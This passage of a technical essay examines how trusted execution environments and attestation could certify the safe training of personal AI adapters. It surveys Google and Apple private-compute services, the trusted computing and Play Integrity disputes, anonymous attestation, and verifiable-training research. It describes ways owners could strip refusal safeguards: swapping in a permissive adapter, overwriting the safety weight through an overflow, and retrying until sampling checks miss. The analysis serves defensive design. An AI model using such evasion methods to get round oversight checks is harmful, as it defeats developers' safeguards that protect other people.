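In December 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) still described training as a promising frontier for this technology. By September 2026, Daly, Xiao and colleagues had used the technology to train Gboard's language models (*Toward provably private learning from federated data*, 2026). Phones used to compute the model updates themselves, but now they upload encrypted training data and servers do the training.

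For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones over 38 days. Another 6.5 million phones received a training task but never completed it, for instance because they lost power or Wi-Fi. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days, and interruptions rarely stopped a phone from uploading. Personal training on a phone would face the same interruptions, so this evidence also favours training adapters on servers.

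An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months and used about a third of the privacy budget (the total privacy loss allowed). People typed about as fast with it as with the previous model. These models had at most 10 million parameters, and all users shared them.

Two other services answer requests from individual users. One, Google's Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models in the cloud for tasks too demanding for a phone. Its first uses included summarising Recorder transcripts in more languages, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. Outsiders can verify less of it than of the statistical system. The servers attest to one another against reference values that Google holds internally, according to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). Google published hashes of the programs but had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

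Google commissioned an outside review from NCC Group (2025), which spent 100 person-days on it, but the scope excluded the AMD platform on which part of the system runs. The reviewers found that the relay that hides users' network addresses could reveal their identities through timing. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google rated the risk as low because the traffic of many users adds noise.

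Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, also runs large models for phones and computers. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish every production version of the server software. Apple devices send requests only to servers that attest that they are running a version in the public log, and the servers must delete the user's data after responding. In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google Cloud, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it.

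None of these deployments trains an adapter for one user. Google's statistical system can train models, but it releases results about many people. Private AI Compute and Private Cloud Compute return a private result to one person, but they only run models that are already trained.

### Adapting the design to one person

A service for personal adapters would both train a model in a TEE and return the result only to its owner. This would require at least two changes to Google's training system.

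Differential privacy would defeat the purpose of a personal adapter, because it would make the adapter nearly the same whether or not the training program had used the owner's messages. Instead, the program would encrypt the finished adapter with a key from the owner's phone and give the developer only its hash. The adapter would then be as personal as one trained on the phone, but only the TEE and this encryption would protect the data.

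Google has found a way to compute statistics without relying on TEEs alone. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a protocol in which phones encrypt their data so that a server can add up the encrypted values and decrypt only the total, with noise included. Each phone submits its data in a single message, and small groups of phones help decrypt the total. Individual values stay encrypted even inside the TEE, so an attack on the TEE doesn't reveal them. Google plans to use the protocol to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work. A personal adapter can't use this protection because there is nobody else's data to add.

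The second change is that the training program would have to contain the approved settings, or check their hashes along with those of the base model and the data filter. In Google's training system, the access policy contains the full text of the training program, but the program can also load settings and other files that the public never sees. This is acceptable for differential privacy if auditors can confirm that the program enforces the privacy limit whatever it loads, but an operator could switch off a safety constraint by loading a weight of zero for it.

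The phone would do little of the work. If the 4,300 messages in the earlier example average 100 bytes each, the phone would upload 430 kilobytes and later download an 11 MB adapter. The server would need more computing power than Google's 10-million-parameter models required, but Chantasantitam and colleagues' experiments suggest that an attested GPU server could provide it.

The developer then has to decide where the adapter runs. If it runs on the phone and the base model's weights are public, an unwilling owner can replace the certified adapter with another one. If it runs on the server, the base model can stay in the data centre, where the owner cannot attach an unapproved adapter to it. This would solve the enforcement problem for a developer with a closed model, without trusting the phone's hardware.

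Under a rule like Apple's, a server running the adapter couldn't keep it between requests. The phone could send an encrypted copy at the start of each session, which would take about four seconds at 20 megabits per second. Or the operator could store the encrypted adapter, and the phone could send only the key.

Wherever the adapter runs, a server is no better than a phone at detecting false messages planted in the owner's history.

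### Proving where a server is

The security advantage over a phone depends on the server being in a guarded building, but an attestation report doesn't show where a machine is. According to Flashbots, an organisation that works on blockchain infrastructure, a report certifies the processor's model, its microcode version and the software state in which the TEE started. A server in somebody's basement can produce an equally valid report. The server's operator could take as long as necessary to extract the attestation key and then forge reports.

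*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by someone who works at the blockchain company Ritual, gives an example. Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines, so anyone with the right Intel processor can run it at home and get a report that looks just like one from Google Cloud.

A custody endorsement fills this gap with a signed statement of who physically holds and guards a machine. The essay describes three schemes and their status in the first half of 2026.

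Data Center Execution Assurance links the TEE's report to a signed statement from a physical or virtual TPM certified by the cloud provider. A machine in a basement has no such TPM. The link has to be cryptographic, because an attacker could otherwise combine that machine's TEE report with a TPM statement from a real data centre.

Proof of Cloud is a registry for cases where the operator can't or won't sign an endorsement. At its first level, human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls a particular processor, which requires checking every processor separately. A planned second level would use the TPM method, and a third would monitor machines continuously, but only the first was running. Outsiders could not yet search the registry.

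Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is the simplest of the three for a verifier. The operator signs an identifier that appears in every report from one processor, and the verifier checks that it matches the identifier in the report. Resetting the processor changes the identifier and invalidates old endorsements, which would help an operator recover after a key theft. Intel had published the scheme but not the tools to use it. Nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD processors, on which Google runs the Gboard word counts and the Recorder analysis.

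Some cloud providers already sign statements about their machines. Amazon signs its Nitro reports, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so it doesn't protect against an Amazon employee with access to the hardware. Microsoft certifies that a machine is in its Azure cloud, but the hardware report covers a layer of Microsoft's software that outsiders can't match to its published source. Google Cloud had no such signature for its standard confidential virtual machines, though work on one was reportedly under way.

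Apple has built something similar for its own servers. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several Apple teams inspect the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. User devices require a certificate that Apple issues only after this inspection. For the machines on Google Cloud, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the hardware in use. Components that could leak user data must also pass checks rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors.

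A phone cannot get the same assurance, because a truthful custody endorsement would say that its owner holds it, and the developer is worried about owners who want to remove the safeguards. The manufacturer can inspect the phone before selling it, but nobody guards it afterwards. The certificate for its attestation key identifies who made the chip, but not what has happened to the chip since. This doesn't matter much if malware is the only threat, because malware cannot open the case.

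### Objections

Many people will object to the data leaving the phone at all. Apple acknowledges that data kept only on users' devices has no central point of attack. Supporters of server training reply that only programs the phone accepted in advance can read the data, and only inside the TEE, and that the key service erases old keys so that nobody can read old uploads.

This erasure is hard to verify because a TEE has no trusted clock. After an upload, a dishonest operator could give the TEE the wrong time so that it keeps a key past its expiry. Cheu and colleagues point out that new keys would then appear to have expired already, so phones would stop uploading. That gives the operator a reason to supply the correct time, but an incentive is weaker than a technical guarantee.

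A breach would also affect more people. Someone who extracted an attestation key from one server might be able to run a fake key service and read everything that phones sent to it. Apple's design limits this damage by having each device encrypt its request for only a few servers, which are selected by a system that doesn't know who the user is. A compromised server can read only a small share of requests, and an attacker can't easily direct a chosen person's requests to it. In Google's design, every copy of the key service holds the same keys, so compromising one copy could expose far more. How well server TEEs resist such attacks therefore matters more to users than to the developer.

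Another objection is that the operator controls physical access to the servers. That helps a developer who is worried about phone owners, but it does little to reassure a user who distrusts the developer. If the developer owns the data centre, a custody endorsement only confirms that the company the user distrusts has the machine.

A physical attack in a large data centre is difficult to hide. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that the attackers would have to get equipment past guards and biometric locks and attach it to a running server, and that several people would know about it. The essay presents secret legal orders as a greater concern. In 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient from telling the customer. The essay argues that a government could use such powers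 to make an operator intercept data around the TEE. It also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google before moving to Apple. Glaze thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the list of trusted parties, and sees the technology's purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive".

A developer of personal adapters could rent attested servers from another company, so that neither company could read the messages without the other's help or a flaw in the TEE. Apple divides control this way on Google Cloud, where Google houses the machines and Apple decides which software its devices will trust. Dividing control is probably the best available answer to the objection, though a government with authority over both companies could still force them to cooperate.

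Finally, using a server requires a connection. This is a minor inconvenience if the adapter runs on the phone, which can upload its messages overnight, download the adapter the next day and work offline in between. If the adapter runs on the server, the owner loses the personalised model whenever the connection fails, and loses it permanently if the operator closes the service. Attested training on the phone also depends on a connection and on the developer, since the phone has to obtain a nonce before training and a certificate afterwards. If the developer stopped issuing certificates, existing adapters would keep working but the phone could not get a new one approved.

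## The case against devices that report on their owners

With an attested server, the user's phone checks a company's machine. On-device attestation reverses this by requiring the phone to show a company what its owner did with it. Some people object to that requirement no matter how well the technology works. They made their case more than twenty years ago, when Microsoft, Intel, IBM and other companies planned to add security hardware to PCs under the name "trusted computing".

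### Trusted computing and its critics

Richard Stallman founded the free software movement, which holds that users should be able to study and change the programs they run. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he begins by asking who a computer should take its orders from, and he renames trusted computing "treacherous computing". He mainly objects that the new hardware would sign statements with keys kept secret from the owner, so that companies could enforce their rules on a machine they had already sold.

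The security researcher Ross Anderson reached a similar view by asking who benefits. In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), he argued that the design would move ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software running on it. He also reported the more charitable view of Roger Needham, who directed Microsoft's research in Europe, that it is sometimes right to constrain a user, for example to stop people from tampering with the odometer before selling a car.

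Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, makes the narrowest version of the objection. In *Trusted Computing*, Schoen (2003) welcomes most of the new hardware, including isolated memory and sealed storage. He objects only to remote attestation, because it treats a program changed by the computer's owner the same as one changed by a virus.

Schoen argues that owners benefit when outsiders cannot tell what software their computers run. Some banks at the time required Microsoft's browser, and customers with other browsers set them to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Programmers had also worked out how Microsoft's file servers communicated and written a free replacement, Samba, which Windows PCs could not distinguish from the original. Attestation would have revealed that the customers were using other browsers and that the servers were running Samba.

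Supporters replied that attestation was voluntary, since an owner could decline to send a report or switch the chip off. Schoen answered that people would face enormous pressure to send one if the services they needed required it. Anderson made the same point about switching the chip off: "you may have more freedom, but end up having less choice". Intel wrote a policy on owner choice and control for its version of the hardware, but Schoen (2003), in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, concluded that the policy could not prevent abuse even if owners had to opt in.

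### Owner override

Schoen proposed a hardware change called owner override. An owner who was physically at the machine and had entered their credentials could order the chip to sign a report describing software of their choice instead of the software actually running. The recipient could not distinguish this report from an accurate one. Malware could not trigger the override, so a report would still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge.

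In personal training, owner override would void the developer's guarantee against an unwilling owner. In the protocol described earlier, the hardware signs the manifest's hash together with the program's measurement. An owner with override could train an adapter with no data filter or safety constraint, put the adapter's hash in a manifest, and make the chip sign that manifest with the approved program's measurement. Every check would then succeed, and the developer would learn only that either the approved program had produced the adapter or the owner wanted the developer to think it had.

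Attestation with owner override still offers some protection against malicious software, which cannot press the override button. A developer could therefore accept Schoen's proposal if the aim is to protect owners from malware, but not if it is to restrain owners. Schoen acknowledges that owner override would make it impossible to prevent cheating in online games or to trust calculations done on strangers' computers. It would also weaken what Schoen calls "paternalist" policies, which protect users from their own mistakes.

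Schoen, in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, reports that the companies had so far resisted the owner override, despite regular contact with EFF. An October 2003 commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, compared the override with regulating the misuse of attestation and did not settle on either. It suggested that lawyers might prefer regulation and technologists the override, but that a company could easily hide anti-competitive motives behind a security justification. For adapters, regulation has the advantage of leaving the developer's guarantee intact. A law could let a developer check the training program but forbid the developer from rejecting phones because they also run a competitor's software.

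### Web Environment Integrity

Schoen's first example of abuse was a website that required an attestation before showing a page. In 2023, Google proposed a similar system called Web Environment Integrity. A site could request a signed description of the visitor's device and software, then decide whether to serve the page.

9to5Google lists the problems Google wanted to detect, including fake engagement, automated traffic to advertisements, bulk account creation and cheating in web games. But a site could use the same description of a visitor's device to turn away people who block advertisements.

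Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* compares the proposal to the old American telephone monopoly. Until 1968, federal rules barred customers from attaching their own equipment to AT&T's network. Once the regulator lifted the ban, people could connect answering machines, cordless phones and eventually modems. The essay concedes that AT&T was partly right about the danger, since its network relied on trustworthy equipment and people learned to make free calls by playing the right tones into it. Internet engineers instead design on the assumption that any other machine may be malicious.

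The Android Developers Blog (2023) announced in November that Google's Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal. Google planned a narrower experiment for media embedded in Android apps.

Critics saw the idea return in 2026. *Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services* (Holwerda, 2026) reports that Google's new version of reCAPTCHA, the test websites use to keep out bots, requires Google Play Services to complete verification on an Android phone. That excludes people who have removed Google's software. In July, Cory Doctorow wrote for EFF that the experiment was as bad as Web Environment Integrity.

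### GrapheneOS and Play Integrity

The longest-running dispute concerns apps. Play Integrity is a Google service that tells an app's developer whether a phone meets one of several standards. Uncertified devices can meet the lowest, but the two higher ones require a Google-certified operating system. GrapheneOS, a version of Android hardened for privacy and security, meets only the lowest.

GrapheneOS's developers say their system is much more secure than the ones Google accepts, and Google's rules give them some support. *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026) explains that phones with Android 12 or older can pass the strictest check without recent security patches, while phones with Android 13 or newer need an update from the past year. An outdated phone can therefore pass a check that a fully patched GrapheneOS phone fails. Google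 says in Android Developers' *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* that it cannot give any security or privacy assurances for an uncertified device, or guarantee that the device isn't relaying for another system.

Unlike Stallman, GrapheneOS does not oppose attestation itself. Its *Attestation compatibility guide* asks app developers to bypass Google's verdict and use Android's hardware attestation directly. The phone's hardware signs a fingerprint of the key that verified the operating system at startup, and the developer compares that fingerprint with a published list of GrapheneOS keys. Each developer could then decide which operating systems to accept.

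A dispute over a Dutch bank's app shows why companies hesitate to rely on hardware attestation. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) collects user reports that the app has intermittently blocked the payment method Wero on uncertified systems since mid-October. The article's Chinese edition, *荷蘭 ASN Bank 的 Wero 付款與 Play Integrity 檢查* (2026), summarises a letter from the organisation that runs Wero, as reposted by users. The organisation argues that hardware attestation can show where a key was created but not whether the app and operating system are intact. GrapheneOS's guide contradicts this, since the signed certificate it describes also identifies the app and the operating system.

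By December 2026, the dispute was unresolved and certification requirements had spread beyond banks. *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (Consumer Rights Wiki, 2026) reports that Volkswagen's app stopped letting GrapheneOS users control their cars, and that the EU's digital identity wallet for Android enforces Play Integrity. *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* (Horne, 2026) reports that GrapheneOS accused Revolut, a financial company, of blocking GrapheneOS users while still supporting Android 9, which was released in 2018.

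GrapheneOS has had little success with regulators. The project's social media account, grapheneos, said in an undated post that it had discussed Play Integrity with the European Commission several times without result. The project also rejects a European alternative, Unified Attestation, which it considers no better than Google's scheme, according to PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026). Simons's *GrapheneOS claims Google is now waging war against it* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the project alleged that Google was pressing phone makers not to work with it. Keverenge reports that GrapheneOS also raised the possibility of suing contractors who block it for banks and governments. Motorola still planned to support GrapheneOS on a 2027 model.

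### Illegitimate or insecure

GrapheneOS argues that Google should not decide which systems people may use, and that attackers can easily bypass Google's checks. Better hardware could make the checks more secure, but that would make them worse if Google has no right to impose them.

In a 2015 postscript, Stallman considered the TPM harmless because it had failed as a way to enforce copy protection by remote attestation. By 2022, a newer version supported attestation properly, so he called the threat "terrifyingly real" in another postscript.

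Anderson expected that anyone with tools and patience could break early chips, but that only serious, well-funded opponents could break later ones. These weaknesses were little comfort to owners, partly because American law already prohibited breaking such protections, and partly because an ordinary owner would be bound by the chip's restrictions even if an expert could defeat them.

A developer of personal adapters therefore cannot answer Stallman by showing that reports are hard to forge, because evidence about the hardware can settle only the claim about security. But if reports are easy to forge, honest owners still give up some control and privacy, while the owners the developer most wants to restrain can evade the restrictions.

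### Who decides what a personal model may learn

An approved procedure determines which of a person's messages may be used to train their model. Suppose someone recovering from addiction writes mostly about drugs, and the data filter removes most of those messages. The adapter would then miss much of what its owner wanted it to learn. The published hash identifies the filter but doesn't show what it removes, and the owner cannot change the filter without losing the developer's certificate.

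The rules can also change after the owner depends on the product, as Stallman warned about software in general. A developer could adopt a stricter filter and withdraw certificates from older adapters. Anderson feared that courts and governments would also use such central controls, first against material that few people would defend and later against political writing. A government could likewise order a developer to filter out certain topics.

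Lock-in, one of the critics' usual worries, is less of a concern with adapters. An adapter adjusts one base model, so it would be of little use with a competitor's model even without attestation. The messages stay on the phone, and the owner can use them to train another adapter elsewhere.

People on uncertified systems could be shut out if the developer relied on a service like Play Integrity. In principle the developer doesn't need such a service, because a TEE isolates the training program from the operating system. The developer could accept an approved program on any system whose hardware can attest to it. But if the runtime that checks certificates is an ordinary app, the developer again has a reason to check the operating system. GrapheneOS's proposal would help in that case, since the developer could add GrapheneOS's keys to the list of accepted systems.

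A report on a phone's operating system also reveals other details about the phone. Android's hardware attestation includes the system's patch level. GrapheneOS publishes a separate key for each phone model, so a developer who checks the report against those keys would also learn the model.

### Conditions on the developer's own service

Supporters can reply that a developer is only setting terms for its own service. Owners can still train whatever they like on an open model, and nobody has to certify the result. App developers have similar reasons for wanting attestation. Tsai (2026), in *Attestation News*, quotes one who is glad that Apple's App Attest is coming to the Mac because it will protect the servers behind an app's intelligence and sharing features.

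This reply is stronger when people have alternatives. A customer can change banks more easily than a citizen can change the issuer of a digital identity. Similarly, the penalty for refusing attestation would be much smaller if a developer required it only for personal adapters, and left the unadapted model available to everyone, than if the developer required it for the phone's only assistant.

The reply also depends on whom the safeguards protect. Refusing to help with a weapon protects other people, as Needham's odometer rule does, while a refusal meant to protect the owner from bad advice is closer to the paternalism Schoen discusses. An approved procedure would be easier to defend if it enforced only refusals that protect other people.

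### Hiding which device signed

Anonymous attestation answers part of the privacy objection, because it can stop a developer from recognising a phone by its certificates. A phone could use a fresh signing key for every service, but the company that certifies those keys might keep a record of which phone received each one. A commenter in *Google broke reCAPTCHA for de-googled Android users* points out that such a log would make reports easy to trace. In 2004, cryptographers at IBM, HP and Intel published a scheme for the TPM, direct anonymous attestation, that avoids this:

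1. The chip chooses a secret number, $f$.
2. The issuer, usually the hardware maker, confirms that the chip is genuine and certifies $f$ without seeing it.
3. To sign a report, the chip produces a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a certified secret, and ties the proof to that report.
4. The verifier checks the proof with the issuer's public key. It learns that a genuine chip signed, but not which one.

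The difficulty is revocation. If nobody can tell which chip signed a report, nobody can easily block a chip whose secret has been stolen. The scheme therefore adds a tag to each report,

$$K = B^f$$

computed in a mathematical group where nobody knows a practical way to recover $f$ from $K$ and $B$. If a thief publishes $f$, the verifier can compute the matching tag for each new report and reject it.

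A thief who keeps $f$ private is harder to stop. If $B$ is random each time, 1,000 forged reports appear to come from 1,000 phones. If $B$ is instead derived from the developer's name, a phone always sends that developer the same tag. The developer would see 1,000 adapters from one apparent phone and could block it. Other developers would receive different tags from the same phone, so developers could not match up their users by comparing tags.

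Later schemes, including one that Intel used for SGX, can block the chip that signed a known bad report without identifying the chip. Every other chip must then prove that it did not sign that report, and this takes more work as the list of bad reports grows. The developer must also know which reports are bad, and it will rarely find out if it never sees the adapters.

GrapheneOS's guide recommends pinning, or accepting reports only from the key that a phone first enrolled. A tag derived from the developer's name would preserve more privacy than pinning. If the phone is already signed in to an account, the tag would reveal little more than whether two accounts share the phone.

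## Whether a report can cover the whole training run

An ordinary attestation report identifies the program that a TEE loaded at the start. It doesn't show which data the program then read, whether an attacker corrupted the program while it ran, or which weights it produced. The protocol for training on the phone adds some of this information by having the program hash its inputs and output and put the result in the report's spare field. That works if the whole run fits inside one TEE and the program stays intact until it requests the signature. Neither is certain on a phone, so several research systems also collect evidence during the run.

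### A record for every task

Guo, Vaswani and colleagues call ordinary reports static and argue that they are hard to connect to a finished model. An auditor who knows only which program started would have to repeat the training to check whether it produces the same model, and even a faithful repeat may give slightly different weights.

Their system, ExclaveFL, which has also gone by the name VerifiableFL, divides training into tasks such as filtering the data, training on one device and averaging the results. Each task ends with a signed record that contains a hash of its code, of every input and of every output. An auditor then joins the records into a graph. Writing $\mathrm{in}(v)$ and $\mathrm{out}(v)$ for the input and output hashes in record $v$, the auditor links record $y$ back to record $x$ whenever

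$$\mathrm{in}(y) \cap \mathrm{out}(x) \neq \emptyset$$

A link means that task $y$ used something that task $x$ produced. The auditor checks the signatures, compares each code hash with a list of approved programs, and looks for missing or unexpected links.

A personal adapter would need only a small graph. In the earlier example, the filter's record would contain the hash of its 4,300 input messages and the hash of its 4,000 output messages. The training record would contain the hashes of those 4,000 messages, the base model and the settings as inputs, and the adapter's hash as the output. If the owner skipped the filter and trained on all 4,300 messages, the data hash in the training record would not match any output of the filter, and the developer could detect the missing link without seeing any of the messages.

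The earlier protocol left out the hash of the user's data because a plain hash lets the developer confirm guesses about a small dataset. ExclaveFL avoids this by mixing a random number, called a salt, into the hash, so only someone who knows the salt can test a guess.

The dataset can stay on an ordinary disk. ExclaveFL packages it with a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes that lets the training program check each block as it reads it. This made sequential reading 62% slower, but training throughput fell by at most 11%, for a small image classifier, and by under 10% for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Running a filter for abusive text as a separate task added 2% to the GPT-2 run. These figures are more informative than the overheads reported for Laminator because they are measured against ordinary unprotected training, so they include the TEE's own slowdown.

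A record proves that a task ran at least once with the stated inputs and outputs, but not that it ran only once. An owner could make twenty valid runs of the approved procedure, each on a different selection of their messages, and register whichever adapter refused least. The developer could limit this by restricting how many nonces it issues to each phone, since every run needs a new one.

### Hardware that holds no secrets

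Guo, Vaswani and colleagues also object to how much a TEE has to keep secret. In a common design, the hardware signs a session key once, and the developer trusts everything that arrives over a connection protected by that key. The session key is stored in the TEE's memory, so an attacker who reads it through a side channel can send any adapter over the connection, even if the attestation key never leaves the chip. A developer who can tolerate leaks from the training program must therefore make sure that the program holds no key signed by the attestation key.

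ExclaveFL's solution is the exclave. Like the transparent enclaves described earlier, an exclave lets the machine's operator read everything inside it but change nothing. The only secret is the attestation key, which stays in a separate security processor that signs each record directly. Exclaves would suit a personal adapter well because the developer needs only integrity.

No processor has an exclave mode yet. AMD's server processors come close, but programs on them use a secret key to communicate with the security processor. Guo, Vaswani and colleagues propose replacing that key with a memory page that only the exclave and the security processor can access, which would require AMD to change its firmware. They emulated the change with a virtual TPM, a program that runs in a more privileged layer of the same confidential virtual machine. The virtual TPM shares the main processor's caches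 with software that an attacker may control, so some of the side-channel risk remains.

The experiments ran on rented cloud servers with AMD processors, plus NVIDIA H100 GPUs for the language models. They give a good estimate of the overhead the records add on a server, but they can't test the security of hardware that hasn't been built. Guo, Vaswani and colleagues also assume that nobody physically extracts the key from the security processor.

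### Corruption while the program runs

ExclaveFL's records identify the code that the hardware loaded. Suppose this code reserves 2,000 bytes for each message but fails to check the length. A malicious app plants a longer message in the owner's history, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. If the weight $\lambda$ of the safety constraint is stored there, the attacker can set it to zero. Because the program had already hashed the correct settings file and its code hasn't changed, every field of the report would match the developer's list, although training ran without the safety constraint.

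This is a data-only attack because it changes a value that the program uses. In a control-flow attack, the overwritten value is an address, and the program jumps to instructions the attacker chose.

Zhang and colleagues' system, Sentinel, can detect both. The developer adds instructions to the training code that log every jump, call, return and branch. A recorder, designed to run in Arm's TrustZone (the TEE on most phone processors), stores the log. Similar systems for other software usually compress the log into a hash, but Sentinel can keep the full path because training repeats the same few operations in a predictable order. The server can then compare this path with the expected one and stop at the first difference.

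The recorder also monitors important variables. The learning rate, batch size and dataset become read-only before training starts, so any later change to them counts as an attack. If $\lambda$ were one of these read-only variables, Sentinel should detect the overlong message. The weights, gradients and loss have to change during training, so Sentinel checks how they change. Only the optimizer, which applies updates, may alter the weights, and gradients must come from the normal backward pass. At the end of each round, the TEE signs the log together with the model update and the server's nonce.

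In the simulation of 100 devices described earlier, hidden triggers never worked against Sentinel. This is not very surprising, because the server rejects any update whose log shows a deviation, and all the simulated attacks deviated, either by switching to a malicious optimizer or by replacing the honest update. Sentinel had a smaller advantage against attacks that only tried to make the model worse. In one test with evenly distributed data, its model reached 67.2% accuracy, while three simpler defences scored about one percentage point higher.

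On the Raspberry Pi computers, Sentinel slowed a small text classifier least and an image model most. The image model's log was about 0.46 KB per training example. At that rate, three passes over 4,000 messages would produce a 5.6 MB log, half the size of the adapter. Deeper models produce longer logs, and a log of every branch might also reveal the length of each message.

Sentinel has to trust privileged software, including the code that enforces memory permissions, which on a phone would normally be part of the operating system. An attacker who controlled the operating system could probably interfere with the log, so Sentinel is best suited to defending against attacks on the training app alone. It doesn't directly defend against physical attacks, though Zhang and colleagues think unusual execution patterns might reveal some of them.

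Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA* (2026), monitor what enters the program instead of what the program does. They reason that every attack of this type starts with an unexpected write, so a complete record of inputs must include the one that caused the damage. A more privileged layer inside the TEE hashes each input $e_i$ before the program can read it and adds the result to a chain:

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(e_i))$$

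The verifier computes the same chain from the inputs it expects. If the final values match, the program received only those inputs, in that order. A corrupted program cannot erase the evidence, because the malicious input is already in the chain and the program has no access to the chain. The program may still crash on an honest input, but Huang and colleagues treat that as a reliability problem rather than an attack.

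Prototypes exist for AMD's server processors and for Penglai, a TEE for the open RISC-V processor design. Training GPT-2 took 0.47% longer. The design does not address side-channel or physical attacks.

EXIA requires the verifier to know the inputs, which seriously limits its use for personal training on a phone. The overlong message would change the chain, but a developer who has never seen the user's messages can't tell what the chain should have been. Huang and colleagues restrict the current version to public data and to programs whose own users check the result.

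The second category includes an attested server. A phone that uploads 4,300 messages has a record of what it sent, so it can compute the chain and confirm that the server's training program received those messages unaltered. On the phone, the developer could use EXIA to check the base model, the filter and the settings. For the code that reads the messages, it would do better to use a programming language that prevents such overflows.

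### Checking a fast processor by sampling

A phone's TEE may have too little memory to train an adapter, and the graphics or neural processor that could do the work quickly may lie outside it. The TEE can instead let the fast processor do the training and repeat a random sample of the work:

1. The fast processor computes a training step.
2. It sends the TEE the result, or a hash of the result, and can no longer change it.
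3. The TEE decides at random whether to check this step.
4. If so, the TEE repeats the step from the same starting point and compares the two results.

The TEE must wait until the fast processor has committed to a result before choosing which steps to check. Otherwise, an attacker could behave honestly only on those steps.

If an attacker alters a fraction $f$ of the steps and the TEE checks $k$ steps chosen independently, the probability of catching at least one altered step is

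$$P = 1 - (1-f)^k$$

Take the earlier run of 1,500 steps. If the attacker alters 75 of them, $f$ is 0.05, and 60 checks catch the attacker with probability $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. The TEE would have repeated only 4% of the work. Sampling is much weaker against an attacker who alters only a few steps:

| Altered steps out of 1,500 | 15 checks | 60 checks | 150 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 79% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
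| 75 | 54% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 15 | 14% | 45% | 78% |
| 3 | 3% | 11% | 26% |

*AFTune*, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, uses sampling to check companies that fine-tune models for customers. It divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. The company stores the intermediate values at the edges of each block and sends the customer their hashes. The customer later picks blocks for a TEE to recompute. Because each block covers only a few layers, the TEE never has to load the whole model.

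This made full fine-tuning of models with 8 and 14 billion parameters take 11% to 36% longer, and adapter training 13% to 17% longer. But the adapter runs had to store 115 to 152 GB of values for every 2,048 training examples. A smaller model and shorter texts would need less, but storage could still be a problem on a phone unless the TEE checked blocks during training and then deleted them.

Detection rates depended heavily on the type of cheating. If the company skipped half the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks caught it 99.3% of the time. If it tampered with a tenth of the model's parameters at a single step, checking half the blocks caught it 50% of the time.

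An owner who wants to remove refusals could cheat in the second way by training a permissive adapter on another computer and substituting it at one step. Every later step would follow the approved procedure but start from the wrong weights. If only one of 1,500 steps is altered, 60 checks would miss it 96% of the time.

The system in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* makes this substitution much harder. It was designed for cases where a company promises to train with differential privacy but might leave out the noise. The TEE keeps the weights and applies every update. The GPU supplies only the average gradient, which determines the direction and size of the update, and the TEE rejects any gradient above a fixed size. This limits the effect of any single false gradient, so an attacker needs many of them.

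The TEE checks each step with probability $p$, so it misses all $M$ false steps with probability $(1-p)^M$. With $p = 0.1$ and 50 false steps, it detects the attack 99.5% of the time. At this rate, training took 4.4% to 14.9% longer on the language tasks, whereas training entirely inside the TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. The saving depended on a server with 64 virtual processors and 512 GB of memory, which ran the checks in the background while the GPU continued training. A phone would have far less spare capacity for these checks.

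The limit on gradient size comes from differential privacy, but a developer could apply the limit to personal adapters without also adding noise. It is less clear how many false steps would be safe. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* tolerates fewer than 50 because they barely improved a cheating company's model in most tests. Those tests measured accuracy and privacy but not refusals, which a few dozen false steps might damage more.

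A GPU and an ordinary processor add numbers in different orders, so rounding gives them slightly different results and the TEE has to accept small discrepancies. An attacker could also exploit this tolerance by making a small change at every step. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* therefore keeps a running total of the discrepancies on checked steps and stops the run when the total is too large. For GPT-2, this limits the hidden changes to 9.5 times the maximum size of one gradient, with at most a 5% chance that an attacker exceeds the limit without being caught. *Trusting What You Cannot See* found that successful attacks on the weights required changes far larger than normal rounding errors. A phone's neural processor may compute less precisely than these GPUs, which would force the developer to set a wider tolerance.

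Sampling also deters cheating only if getting caught has consequences. A phone's owner may lose only one night of training, whereas a company caught cheating loses its customers. If each attempt has a 95.4% chance of detection, an owner who can keep restarting will succeed after about 22 attempts on average, or three weeks of nightly training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* suggests recording a failure in sealed storage so that the same TEE cannot obtain a certificate later. This requires protection against rollback. The owner could also cut the power as soon as a check began, so the developer should count unfinished runs as well as failed ones.

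### Whether the data are really the user's

None of this evidence shows where the training data came from. AFTune's checks start from the published hash of the base model and the customer's own copy of the data, both of which the customer trusts. A developer checking a phone has only the published hash. A hash of the user's messages can prove that they didn't change after the program hashed them, but not that anybody sent them.

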